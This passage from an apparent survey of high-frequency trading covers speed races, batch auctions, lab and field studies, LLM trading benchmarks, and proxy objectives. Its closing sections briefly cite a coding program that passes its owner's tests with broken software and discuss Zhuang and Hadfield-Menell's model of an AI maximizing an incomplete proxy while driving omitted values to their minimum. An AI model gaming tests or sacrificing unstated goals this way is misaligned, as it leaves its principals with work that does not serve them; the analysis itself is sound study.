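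Half the groups got private clues that were right 75% of the time. If the price starts at 50, trading at once on such a clue earns 25 units on average. Waiting for the truth earns only about 17.5, even if nobody else trades, because the seven public clues will have moved the price most of the way to the true value. The other groups' clues were right only 54% of the time. Trading at once then earns about 4 units, so waiting is more profitable.

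The students with good clues rushed, as the theory predicts. In the last 10 of the 30 trials, they made almost 75% of their trades in the first period and over 90% in the first two. Only one decision in 320 was to wait for the truth.

Rushing makes the early price much more accurate and the final price slightly less accurate, as in Dugast and Foucault's model of cheap raw signals. If all eight students rush and follow independent clues, the price after the first period is on average about 9 units from the true value, and the public clues later reduce the error to about 4. If everyone waits, the average error is still 41 units after the first public clue and 17.5 after the last, before it falls to zero in the final period. The real errors were probably somewhat larger, since about 15% of trades went against the trader's own information.

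The students with poor clues also traded early, although they would have earned more by waiting. The median trade came between the second and fourth periods, depending on the session. One patient student in a group was enough to reveal the true value, but in some trials nobody waited. If all eight trade on the poor clues, the final error is about 17 units, roughly four times the error after the rush on good clues.

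About a third of these students seemed to care more about being right than about making money. Suppose the price is 90 and a student thinks there is an 80% chance that the asset is worth 100 and a 20% chance that it is worth nothing. Buying would be right four times in five, but it would lose 10 units on average, while selling would gain 10. A student who wants to be right buys, which pushes the price further above the 80 that the student's information justifies. In the groups with good clues, this habit lost students money and died out, but the students with poor clues did not learn to wait.

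Kendall (2020) again found more rushing where the theory predicts it in the published version, *Market Panics, Frenzies, and Informational Efficiency*, along with trend-chasing that lost information traders should have used according to the theory. In *Market rushes* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, Kendall says that prices in a rush can get "pushed far away from fundamentals" in the short term. The groups with good clues support this only weakly, because their early prices should have been closer to the true value than if they had waited. Participants could also trade only once, so no one could come back to correct a mistake. Patient investors in a real market can do that, though they have to pay for research that Kendall's students got for free.

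### Spending on speed in the laboratory

Kendall's students could only decide when to trade. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican (2019) let students buy speed and tested whether a speed bump would discourage them from buying it. A speed bump is a delay that an exchange deliberately adds to orders. They ran a pilot with 56 management undergraduates at the University of Toronto, mostly in groups of three.

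In each round, a stale quote offered 100 coins to the first student whose order arrived. A computer playing the market maker tried to cancel the quote, which took five seconds on average, as did an order from a student who bought no speed. Each student had 10 or 20 coins to spend on speed or keep, and spending them all cut the student's average to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the group's technology.

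With the middle technology, if nobody buys speed, each of the three students wins a quarter of the time and expects 25 coins. If only one student spends everything, that student expects 57. If all three spend everything, each expects 31, only 6 coins more than if nobody had spent, but each has spent at least 10 coins to gain those 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Budish and colleagues described.

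The students spent most of their money on speed, and only one kind of delay reduced their spending by much:

| Speed bump | Money spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Fixed delay for everyone | 75% |
| Random delay for everyone | 71% |
| Fixed delay for students only | 60% |
| Random delay for students only | 59% |

A fixed delay for everyone leaves the order of arrival unchanged, so speed is worth as much as before. If only the students' orders are delayed, the market maker has time to cancel its quote before they arrive. With a three-second delay, it does so 45% of the time, so each coin spent on speed brings in 45% less. The students keep competing on speed because they still have to beat each other whenever the quote survives.

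Lengthening the delay by two seconds reduced spending by only about 5 percentage points. With a five-second delay and the middle technology, a student whose two rivals spend everything would do better to spend nothing than to match them. Students facing a five-second delay still spent more than half their money on average. That may have been too much, though spending part of it could have made sense.

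Khapko and Zoican expected that random delays for all students would increase spending on speed, because a fast student gains more when rivals happen to be delayed longer. They found no increase, but with only 18 groups they could easily have missed a modest one. The experiment also cannot show whether speed harms prices, since the prize was always 100 coins and students had nothing to value.

### Continuous trading and batch auctions

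In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) measured pricing errors. They recreated the sniping model in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with 24 markets of six participants each. Half the markets used a continuous order book, and the rest used a batch auction, which collected orders for three seconds and then carried out all possible trades at a single price.

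The asset's value, which everyone could see, started at 100 and jumped at random. Participants chose whether to be market makers, snipers or neither, and a computer carried out their choices. They could also pay to cut their latency from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. In the continuous market, the faster connection could decide any race. In the batch auction, it helped only if the value jumped between 0.5 and 0.1 seconds before the end of a batch, or about 13% of the time.

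The researchers tried a calm market, a volatile one with few ordinary investors, and a volatile one with more investors and more expensive speed. Each cell gives the result for continuous trading first and batch auctions second:

| | Calm | Volatile, few investors | Volatile, more investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants buying speed | 56% / 20% | 69% / 32% | 69% / 21% |
| Participants sniping | 31% / 21% | 58% / 15% | 50% / 14% |
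| Best available spread | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.15 |
| Typical pricing error | 0.35 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.46 / 0.38 |

Batch auctions did better on every measure. Pricing errors were 39% smaller in the calm market and about 20% smaller in the volatile ones. The software had some flaws, but one probably worked against the auctions. The software mistakenly favoured earlier orders within a batch when prices were equal, which gave participants an extra reason to buy speed.

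Participants in the continuous markets sniped less than theory predicts. In the model, five of the six participants snipe and all six buy speed. In the calm laboratory market, fewer than a third sniped and more than half acted as market makers.

Nobody in this experiment had to work out what the asset was worth, so the pricing errors came from spreads and stale quotes. They therefore measure short-run price efficiency and do not show whether slower trading would encourage research. The measure also counts only completed trades, so if the value jumped just after an auction, the last price could be wrong for nearly three seconds without adding to the error. Aldrich and López Vargas say that the results apply to real markets only as far as the sniping model describes those markets well.

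### Algorithms that trade too soon

In both of these experiments, a faster order was always an advantage in a race, but speed can hurt a trader who is bargaining over a price. In *Speed Traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) recruited 746 students in Wuhan and had most of them trade against simple algorithms. Each seller had a private cost for every unit and each buyer a private value, so they had gains to share. Fast algorithms could submit an order about once a second, and slow ones about once every five seconds.

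When people and algorithms were equally represented among buyers and sellers, fast algorithms took 50.0% of the possible gains and people took 49.0%. Slow algorithms took 47.3% and people took 51.1%. But when all the algorithms were on one side of the market, or there were only one or two sellers, the fast ones generally did worse than both the slow ones and people. An algorithm that revises its price after every rejected offer may make concessions too quickly if it acts often. These results are evidence about who profits from speed, but they don't test how well a price estimates a shared value, because sellers' costs and buyers' values differed from person to person.

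### A benchmark for fast language models

The algorithms in Wuhan followed simple rules, whatever their speed. Larger language models, by contrast, usually give better answers but take longer. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, built a trading simulation called HFTBench to study this trade-off.

The simulation replays the prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on August 5, 2024, when stock markets fell steeply worldwide. When the gap between the bid and the ask exceeds 2%, a model receives recent prices, its cash balance and the time left in the day, and decides whether to trade. The simulated exchange ranks models by response time and gives the faster ones better prices. The score is the day's profit as a percentage of the $10,000 in starting cash, so slow responses and bad trades can both lower it.

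The researchers also wrote a program, FPX, that makes a model faster by storing some of its numbers less precisely. Language models often use 16 bits for each number. Using 8 bits speeds up the calculation with little loss of quality, while using 4 bits is faster still but can ruin the answers. FPX runs each layer of the model both ways on sample text and calculates

layer's error = size of the change in its output at 4 bits / size of its output at 16 bits.

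It then uses 4 bits for the layers with the smallest errors and 8 bits for the rest. The user decides what fraction of layers to compress to 4 bits. Kang and colleagues tried different fractions and reported the best one for each model and task. The method can therefore be tuned to a task, but it does not adjust the balance between speed and quality for each trade.

These were the six best results:

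| Model size (parameters) | Average bits | Response time | Day's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 7.2 (FPX) | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 (FPX) | 386 ms | −7.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |

The larger model won although it took almost twice as long to respond as the fastest model in the table. Speeding it up by running more of its layers at 4 bits helped only up to a point. It earned 26.5% with a fifth of its layers at 4 bits, 12.9% with two fifths, and nothing with three fifths, at which point it no longer worked. Speeding up the smaller model mostly made it lose more.

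The exact returns deserve little weight because they come from two shares on one day, and the researchers chose the best compression on the same data. The 7-billion-parameter model lost about 6 percentage points less with FPX than at 8 bits, even though FPX makes it slightly faster and less precise, and both changes had seemed to increase its losses. Chance could easily explain differences of that size. The 26.52% that the paper's abstract presents as an improvement in the daily return is the return itself, and the improvement over the plain 8-bit version is 3.4 percentage points.

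HFTBench also differs greatly from real high-frequency trading. London firms typically raced each other within 179 microseconds, and even the fastest response in the table took about 2,000 times as long. A 2% gap between bid and ask is more than 30 times the average spread in the London data. The result is more relevant to slower trading programs, which have time to read and reason.

In the same paper, the best balance was different for the video game *Street Fighter*. A model with 3 billion parameters won with a response time of 195 milliseconds. The game can process only about five actions a second, so a model gains almost nothing by responding in less than 200 milliseconds. A batch auction limits the reward for speed in a similar way.

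### Faster and more accurate at once

Sometimes a better design improves both speed and accuracy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making*, tested META, a trading system that looks up similar past situations before a language model predicts whether a price will rise or fall. They compared two ways of finding those situations, one that matches written market reports and one that matches lists of numbers, such as recent prices and trading volumes.

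Searching by numbers took about 0.006 seconds instead of 3.1 seconds. META also predicted the direction correctly more often for all five assets. Accuracy rose from 50% to 52% for crude oil, from 56% to 64% for S&P 500 futures, and from 50% to 61% for a Nasdaq fund.

This improvement came from the lists of numbers, which differed more than the written reports. The reports were so alike that the system could hardly distinguish useful precedents from useless ones. Saving three seconds could not have affected the score, because each price record covered four hours and the simulation ignored trading delays. The study shows that a slow method can also be a poor one, and that replacing it need not involve a trade-off between speed and quality. For HFTBench's 14-billion-parameter model, more speed reduced quality only after the researchers had made the easy improvements.

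The accuracy figures look noisy. A program that chose at random was right only about 40% of the time for the Nasdaq fund and 41% for S&P 500 futures, but over a large sample it should be right close to 50% of the time. Differences of a few points may therefore mean little.

Accuracy is also an imperfect proxy for profit, as it was for Kendall's students. META predicted the direction of crude oil prices correctly 56% of the time, but did worse than random choices on the study's measure of how well predictions matched returns. A trader can be right more often than wrong and still lose money if the wrong calls come before the largest price moves.

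### Profit without valuation

HFTBench avoids that problem by scoring profit directly, but profit over one day still doesn't test valuation. In the unsold-goods example, a model that bought on the sales headline would make 10% that day, while one that found the unsold goods and sold the share short would make nothing until months later. A developer who chose between them by one-day profit would keep the model that missed the unsold goods.

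*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on trading systems built around language models, including studies published up to September 2026. Researchers had tested 80 of these systems by letting them make trades, and explicitly included trading costs in the results for 47. Ignoring costs overstates returns most for the systems that trade most often. A program that gains 0.05% on each of 100 trades a day appears to make about 5%, but if each trade costs 0.06%, it loses about 1%. The survey also found that 50 studies kept their training and test periods in the proper order, and 48 dealt with the bias that comes from testing only on companies that survived.

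Such precautions help establish whether a reported profit is real, but they do not show whether the system's trades made prices more accurate. A simulation that replays old prices cannot show this either, because the recorded prices stay the same whatever the model does. Testing it requires a market where the models' own orders move the price and the experimenter knows the asset's value, as in Kendall's laboratory. Rewarding some models according to the price a minute later, and others according to the asset's final value, would then show how much the choice of reward matters.

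## Field evidence from rules that reduce the reward for speed

In Aldrich and López Vargas's experiment, students spent less on speed and priced an asset more accurately in batch auctions, but they could all see what the asset was worth. Investors in real markets have to work that out, and a rule that slows trading could change how much effort they put into it. Since 2010, several exchanges and regulators have changed the reward for speed, sometimes for unrelated reasons, and researchers have compared prices before and after the changes.

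### How a batch auction sets a price

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and treats them as if they had arrived together. It then executes every trade at the single price that lets the most shares change hands.

Suppose a share is worth $20.00 and a market maker offers 100 shares at $20.01. News raises the value to $20.10, but the market maker's computer has frozen and cannot cancel the offer. When the interval ends, the exchange holds these orders:

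| Order | Price | Shares | Arrival after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker sells | $20.01 | 100 | Already waiting |
| Firm A buys | $20.04 | 100 | 1 millisecond |
| Firm B buys | $20.07 | 100 | 3 milliseconds |
| Firm C buys | $20.09 | 100 | 40 milliseconds |

In a continuous book, firm A would have bought the shares at $20.01 and gained nine cents on each. In the auction, three firms want shares and only one can have them, so the price must be above $20.07 and no higher than $20.09. Firm C wins because it bid the most, although it arrived last. If the exchange takes the middle of that range, firm C pays $20.08 and the market maker loses two cents a share instead of nine. Aldridge explains that if two firms bid the same price, the exchange divides the shares between them in proportion to their orders.

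A market maker whose computer is working will usually have time to cancel outdated quotes before an auction closes. Speed still helps when news arrives just before the close, as it did in the laboratory. But if auctions ran every tenth of a second, a lead of 79 microseconds, the average in London's races, would matter for fewer than one in a thousand pieces of news.

Longer intervals between auctions protect market makers better but make everyone wait longer. An order that arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average, and no new trade price can form until the next auction. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, compared intervals by taking the orders sent to a continuous market and matching them in auctions instead. Auctions one second apart produced nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market, while auctions one minute apart made price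 crashes much less severe. Traders would send different orders if the rules changed, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

### A delay of 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX instead uses a speed bump that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. As in Khapko and Zoican's experiment, an equal delay for everyone doesn't help a market maker racing to cancel an ordinary quote. The delay does protect pegged orders, which customers ask the exchange to keep at a price such as the midpoint between the best bid and ask on all American exchanges. IEX's own computer updates these orders without the delay.

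Suppose the midpoint on other exchanges rises from $20.00 to $20.02. A fast trader's order to buy at $20.00 reaches IEX 100 microseconds later, but IEX holds it until 450 microseconds after the rise. If IEX receives the new midpoint at 200 microseconds, it moves its customer's offer to $20.02 before releasing the order, so the fast trader can't buy at $20.00.

This works only when other exchanges' quotes already show the right price. A trader with a 50-millisecond lead on a Truth Social post could still buy at the old midpoint, because the lead is more than a hundred times as long as the delay and quotes elsewhere might not have moved by the time the delay ends.

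Delays seem to discourage fast trading, since Ibikunle and colleagues' estimates of both kinds of HFT fell after Amex introduced one. But the estimates don't show whether slower investors did more research. The best field evidence on research comes from a rule about prices rather than time.

### Nickel ticks for small American companies

In October 2016, the Securities and Exchange Commission began raising the tick from one cent to five for the shares of about 1,200 randomly chosen small companies. A control group of other small companies kept the one-cent tick. The larger tick was meant to let market makers earn more from each trade and to attract more liquidity, more analysts and eventually more investors to the companies.

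A wider tick also removes many chances to snipe. If a share is worth $20.00, a market maker might offer it at $20.01 under the old tick and at $20.05 under the new one. If news then raises the share's value by three cents, a fast trader can profit by buying at $20.01 but not at $20.05. However, a wider tick gives traders another reason to be fast. Nobody can undercut an offer at $20.05 by a cent, so sellers queue at that price and the first in the queue sells first. The wider tick could therefore have either increased or reduced algorithmic trading.

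Algorithmic trading fell on all four of the measures that Charles Lee and Edward Watts used in *Tick Size Tolls*. Investors also seem to have done more research before companies reported their earnings. Share prices in the weeks before a report became better predictors of the earnings surprise, which is the difference between actual and expected earnings divided by the usual size of that difference. If a company's earnings usually differ from forecasts by 5 cents a share and this time beat them by 10 cents, the surprise is 2. Prices and trading volume then reacted less to the report, as expected if more of the news was already in the price.

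The published version of *Tick Size Tolls* adds evidence that does not depend on prices. Web traffic to EDGAR, the public database where American companies file their accounts, rose before earnings reports. The pilot companies' share prices also moved less closely with the market index. Lee and Watts take this as a sign that the prices contained more information about the companies themselves, though such movements are as ambiguous here as in Gider and colleagues' study.

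This is a firmer basis for a causal claim than Weller's study, which had to rely on differences in share price. Because the regulator chose the companies at random, the two groups should have differed only by chance. As in Weller's study, less algorithmic trading went with more anticipation of earnings. Companies' investment also became more sensitive to their share prices as algorithmic trading fell, as one would expect if managers found those prices more informative.

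By other measures the pilot made markets worse. Spreads widened and trading volume fell. Prices responded more slowly to company news and strayed further from value for short periods. In the unsold-goods example, the share might have taken longer to reach $22 after the sales headline, but more people might have phoned the wholesalers. The pilot seems to have improved price informativeness while harming short-run price efficiency.

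Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2019) found that, among shares whose spreads had been small, the wider tick lowered prices by 1.75% to 3.2% compared with the control group. A $20 share that pays $1 a year forever would fall to between $19.36 and $19.65, as if investors required a return of about 5.1% or 5.2% instead of 5%. The direct cost of trading at wider spreads explained only a small part of the fall, so investors may also have demanded a higher return for holding shares that were harder to sell. A manager planning a factory would then have a more informative share price to learn from, but would pay more to raise the money to build it.

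The pilot changed what everyone earned from posting quotes, so its effects cannot be attributed to speed alone. An investor who had done research and bought patiently with limit orders earned a wider spread while building a position. This may have encouraged some of the extra research, and a rule that only delayed orders would not have the same effect. As in Weller's study, much of what investors learned was only foreknowledge. The pilot lasted two years, which is too short to test whether prices became better at predicting earnings five years ahead.

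### Taiwan gives up its auctions

Taiwan made the opposite change. For years its stock exchange was the only large one that matched orders mainly through batch auctions. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market as a whole worked better with the shorter intervals, although Aldridge describes their results on price efficiency as mixed. These changes mainly test the drawbacks of making traders wait. The shorter interval would hardly have revived sniping, because five seconds is still about 28,000 times as long as the window in which London's firms race each other.

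The larger change came on March 23, 2020, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange moved to continuous trading for most of the day, keeping auctions for the open and the close. The exchange pointed out that other major markets already traded continuously, and expected the change to make trading more efficient and transparent. It also introduced orders that trade immediately or not at all, the type the snipers used in the London example.

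*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) studies the 100 largest companies. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, so the paper matches each share with a similar one in South Korea, where the pandemic had followed a similar course. The main comparison also leaves out February, March and April 2020.

They split the effective spread into two parts. Suppose an investor buys at $20.02 when the midpoint is $20.00, and 15 seconds later the midpoint is $20.01. The seller received two cents more than the midpoint, but one cent of that has already gone because the price moved. The other cent covers the seller's remaining costs and profit. The Taiwanese averages, doubled so that they cover both a purchase and a sale, were:

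| Basis points | Auctions | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|
| Lost as prices moved | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Left for other costs and profit | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| Effective spread | 22.4 | 23.5 |

After adjustment for the Korean shares, trading volume, volatility and trade size, the loss from price movements rose by 36.4%, as the sniping model predicts. The rest of the spread fell by 10.9%, perhaps because market makers could sell unwanted shares at any moment instead of once every five seconds. The effective spread rose by 5.1%, or about 57 cents on a $10,000 trade, compared with the $30 in transaction tax that the seller paid.

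The rise in total trading costs is less certain than the rise in the loss. In basis points, the two adjusted changes are about +1.7 and −1.9, which would leave total costs almost unchanged. This result may differ from the rise in costs because of how the researchers standardised each share's figures. Costs rose most clearly in the most heavily traded third of the sample, where public signals trigger races most often. In the least traded third, the two effects cancelled out.

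Prices became neither clearly more nor clearly less efficient. One of the tests measured how slowly a share responds to movements in the whole market:

delay = 1 − (variation explained by the market's current move / variation explained by its current move and the ten before it).

If the current move explains 15% of the variation in a share's price, and adding the earlier moves raises this to 20%, the delay is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25. If the price always responds at once, the earlier moves explain nothing extra and the delay is zero. Indriawan and colleagues found an improvement in one of the four main measures and no significant change in the other three. Continuous trading did not noticeably speed up price responses in these companies, even though snipers had more reason to trade.

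Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang (2026) examined the same switch. Aldridge reports that liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for medium-sized and small companies, while large ones had only a marginal gain in efficiency. This mostly agrees with the study of the 100 largest companies, where the case for continuous trading was also strongest among the least traded shares. The result is a little surprising, because an auction gathers scattered orders and might be expected to help most where orders are few.

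Faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors lost more in smaller companies, so better prices and a more liquid market did not make everyone better off. But the smaller companies' shares earned unusually high returns when the switch came. Together with the fall in American share prices under the wider tick, this suggests that investors will pay more for shares they can trade easily.

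Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) gives a much more favourable account of the same switch, reporting that spreads narrowed and the number of shares on offer more than doubled, rising four- or fivefold in the most liquid companies. Indriawan and colleagues found wider quoted spreads and, if anything, slightly fewer shares on offer. Measurement could explain some of this gap, because an auction market has no continuous quotes, so researchers must construct them from the orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities is also one of the world's largest market makers and has a commercial interest in which design regulators prefer.

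All these studies concern trading costs and short-run price efficiency. None tests whether Taiwanese prices became better at predicting company earnings, so the gains in smaller companies do not contradict the American pilot. Taiwanese investors may have done either more or less research after 2020.

### European auctions that borrow their prices

Batch auctions have spread in Europe, but exchanges there run them alongside the continuous order book, and most of the auctions take their prices from it. They therefore do not test the proposal by Budish and colleagues, which was to replace the continuous book with auctions.

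Periodic auctions last about a tenth of a second and start when an order or a possible match appears. They became popular in 2018, after new European rules limited "dark" trading, in which nobody sees the orders before a trade. The auctions' share of trading on European venues rose from about 0.5% in January to 2.4% in August, then settled around 1.7%. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) asked the industry why and received 33 replies. In ESMA's *Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019), only about a quarter of respondents named avoiding the limits as the main reason. Others liked trading at the midpoint or thought auctions reduced the influence of high-frequency traders.

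Some respondents told ESMA that 99.9% of orders in the auctions were pegged to prices elsewhere and that 80% traded at the midpoint. People often mistake these figures for ESMA's own count. A slight majority of respondents still thought that the auctions helped to form prices, but ESMA doubted it. All the systems kept the auction price within the best bid and ask on other markets, and most automatically changed any limit order priced outside that range.

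That rule removes the price competition that makes a batch auction work. In the earlier example, firm C won by bidding $20.09. If quotes elsewhere were still $20.00 and $20.01, a European system would have cut all three bids to $20.01, and the market maker would have sold at the stale price. A pegged order is protected only if the price it copies is current, and somebody else has to update that price in the continuous book.

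Results from Europe differ by market. According to *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024), Zhang and Ibikunle (2023) found that auctions lasting less than a second reduced losses to better-informed traders, but that spreads widened and price changes became easier to predict from earlier ones, a sign of lower short-run efficiency. The sniping model predicts narrower spreads. The same paper describes a 2024 study of Germany's electricity market that used real data to estimate the effect of replacing continuous trading entirely with auctions. It found less trading but lower costs and prices closer to fundamental value. This is closer to what Budish and colleagues had in mind, but the market never made the change, and traders might have changed their orders if it had.

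ESMA (2026) reports that ordinary continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025 as trading moved to closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and banks' and trading firms' own systems. By April 2026, periodic auctions accounted for 13% of volume and continuous trading for 52%, according to the trading firm Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026). Virtu counts trading differently from ESMA, so the 13% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2019. As trading moves to auctions that copy prices from the continuous book, fewer orders are left in the book to set those prices.

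According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange has replaced its continuous book with frequent batch auctions. One reason may be that exchanges charge fees on trading volume, which continuous trading can increase. After Taiwan switched to continuous trading, volume in its largest companies rose by 5.8% relative to Korea. An exchange can therefore profit from a speed race that costs investors money.

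### Filtering out fast trading

High-frequency trading fell sharply in South Korea in 2026 without any new limit on speed. That May, new exchange-traded funds aimed to double the daily return on a single share, such as Samsung Electronics. Many private investors lost heavily when the market fell in July, and the government made the funds harder to buy. *‘시사기획 창’ 주식 주문 버튼 누르기도 전에…돈 벌어간 초고속 매매의 실체* (정, 2026), a preview of a television documentary, reports that high-frequency trading in exchange-traded funds then dropped by 60% in a month. The figure needs better support. If it is right, high-frequency trading firms depended more on private investors' orders than on public signals, since in the sniping model the prize for speed hardly changes with the number of investors.

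In a speech on November 14, 2026, Zhou Xiaochuan, who once headed both China's central bank and its securities regulator, argued that trading at too high a frequency easily loses touch with fundamentals and amplifies market swings, according to 金融界's *过高频交易容易脱离基本面，中国人民银行原行长周小川发声* (2026). He made a more general proposal, that regulators give the market a "low-pass filter" by adjusting how much traders can profit, when information comes out and how exchanges match orders.

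The term comes from engineering. A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. A simple version updates its output once a minute:

new output = 0.9 × old output + 0.1 × latest input.

If a false headline pushes a $20 share down to $19 for one minute, the filter's output falls by only 10 cents and then recovers. If the share's value really has dropped to $19 and stays there, the output moves halfway to $19 in about seven minutes and 90% of the way in 22. The filter treats true and false news alike, so it reduces the error from false news but also delays the response to true news.

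A filter that works over minutes or hours would also fail to correct slow errors, such as the three-month error in the unsold-goods example. Slower matching could correct them only indirectly, by making research more profitable. The American pilot gives some reason to hope for that, but a one-second auction might not have this effect, since it hardly changed prices in Jagannathan's comparison.

Adjusting profits, as Zhou suggests, could distinguish more directly between fast and slow information. One way to adjust them would be to tax every sale at 0.1%. An analyst who sold the overpriced share at $22 would pay about two cents of a $6 gain. A sniper who made a cent on a $20 share would owe twice that in tax and would stop trading. But the market maker in the first example, who earned $9 by buying 300 shares and selling them at $20.03, would owe $6 and have to widen the spread to stay in business.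 Taiwan deals with this by charging market makers 0.15% on their sales, half of what other sellers pay.

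## Proxy objectives in other automated decision systems

A tax on trades or a slower auction changes what traders can profit from. Whether that fixes a faulty proxy depends on whose goal the proxy was meant to serve.

A trading firm's goal is profit, so if a faster connection makes it more money, none of the measures it relies on has failed. On this view, the trading case is an example of the gap between private and social reward that Hirshleifer described in 1971, not of Goodhart's law. Similarly, when a factory saves money by polluting a river, profit is still the right measure of the factory's own success, but people downstream bear part of its costs.

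The market is itself a system whose rules legislators, regulators and exchanges chose. They let traders keep their profits partly because profit is supposed to pay for useful information. For anyone designing those rules, trading profit is the reward and useful information is the goal. A firm that profits by using a shorter cable to trade faster earns the reward without providing that information.

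This reply fits the loss of research better than it fits the speed race, because Goodhart's law is about relationships that weaken under pressure. In the sniping model, the prize is 9.1 cents a minute whether messages take milliseconds or microseconds, and prices are equally accurate either way. More pressure makes nothing worse, so the race looks like a constant loss caused by badly designed rules. In Dugast and Foucault's model, the late price's error rose from 0.12 to 0.16 as raw signals became free and traders gave up on better ones. However, the evidence for the speed race is much stronger than the evidence for the loss of research.

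The dispute also affects which other systems make good comparisons. Trading is more like a video site that keeps people watching things they later regret than a coding program that passes its owner's tests with software that does not work. The video site still earns its advertising revenue, and the firms that win trading races similarly have little reason to change the rules. The coding program's owner bears the loss and so has a strong reason to write better tests.

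### Trading failures by type

Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure cover most of what goes wrong in trading:

| Example | Kind | Why the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| A program takes a headline's score at face value | Regressional | The highest scores tend to contain the most noise |
| A program follows volume in a panic, as in 2010 | Extremal, partly causal | Volume no longer indicates lasting buyers, and the program adds to it |
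| A firm buys a shorter cable | Causal | Profit rises without any new information |
| A hacker posts a false headline | Adversarial | The forger knows what traders react to |

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech on the Bank of England's website, Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices, by bad luck or an adversary's design, could flip a trading program from "buy" to "strong sell". He bases the question on work from 2014, in which researchers made neural networks misclassify images by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. In his illustration, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Training a network on such examples can make it harder to fool.

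The loss of research does not fit any of the four kinds well. The extremal kind is the closest match, because cheap signals can push the market into conditions where research is no longer profitable. A raw signal is as reliable after it becomes cheap as it was before, and nobody has forged it, but fewer people produce the better signal.

### When more optimisation still helps

The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* argues that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising a proxy is worse than doing nothing. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the best policy is usually to maximise the proxy.

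Suppose a fund ranks shares by a score that equals the true change in value plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the highest-scoring share out of 10 has a true change 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest-scoring share out of 1,000 has a true change 2.29 standard deviations above it. The gap between the winning score and the true change is larger in the larger group, but the winning share is still better on average.

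This works only if the noise stays roughly the same size. Suppose one score in 1,000 also contains a data error that adds an enormous amount to it. A fund choosing among 10 shares will rarely see such an error. A fund choosing among 10,000 will see about ten and will almost certainly pick one of those shares, so it does no better than if it had looked at only ten. The misdated United bankruptcy story was a similar error, rare and far larger than ordinary noise.

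Proxies also do harm when raising them means giving up something else. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, because extra machines do not change the nails, but a bad one for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller.

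Even then, the harm depends on where the factory starts. If its nails are far too big, a smaller mould lets it make more nails of a better size. But people usually make such easy improvements early because nobody objects to them. Most real systems have therefore reached a point where more of one thing means less of another, and pushing hard on one measure eventually does more harm than good. In trading, adding a news program without disturbing the analysts' work is like adding a machine, while dismissing analysts to pay for the program is like changing the mould.

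### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a general model of this kind of trade-off. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot, which stands for any AI system, receives an objective that includes only some of them. The robot maximizes this objective with limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value.

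If this process converges, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, but they could equally be the speed x and accuracy y of prices. Total value is x + y, and the limit on resources is

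2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of speed or accuracy therefore doubles the resources that attribute uses. The best feasible choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that starts at 2 and 2 and maximises speed alone might go through these steps:

| Step | Speed | Accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Spend all unused resources on speed | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
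| Cut accuracy to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Cut accuracy to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| Cut accuracy to −5, if that is possible | 4.32 | −5.00 | −0.68 |

The proxy works well until the unused resources run out. After that, the robot gives up one unit of accuracy for 0.17 units of speed, and then another for 0.08. Its own score never falls, so it has no reason under its objective to stop.

Speed cannot exceed about 4.32 in this example, so the total can fall without limit if accuracy can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that every incomplete proxy can do this kind of unlimited damage if and only if a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than any standard they set.

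Neth makes two objections to this condition. First, it does not guarantee harm, because the damage depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. If accuracy cannot fall below zero, the robot in the table finishes at 4.25, slightly better than where it started, even though compactness holds. Second, the condition rules out any scale of value with a worst possible score. Setting a minimum for the total would violate compactness, but the robot would still end up in the same bad state.

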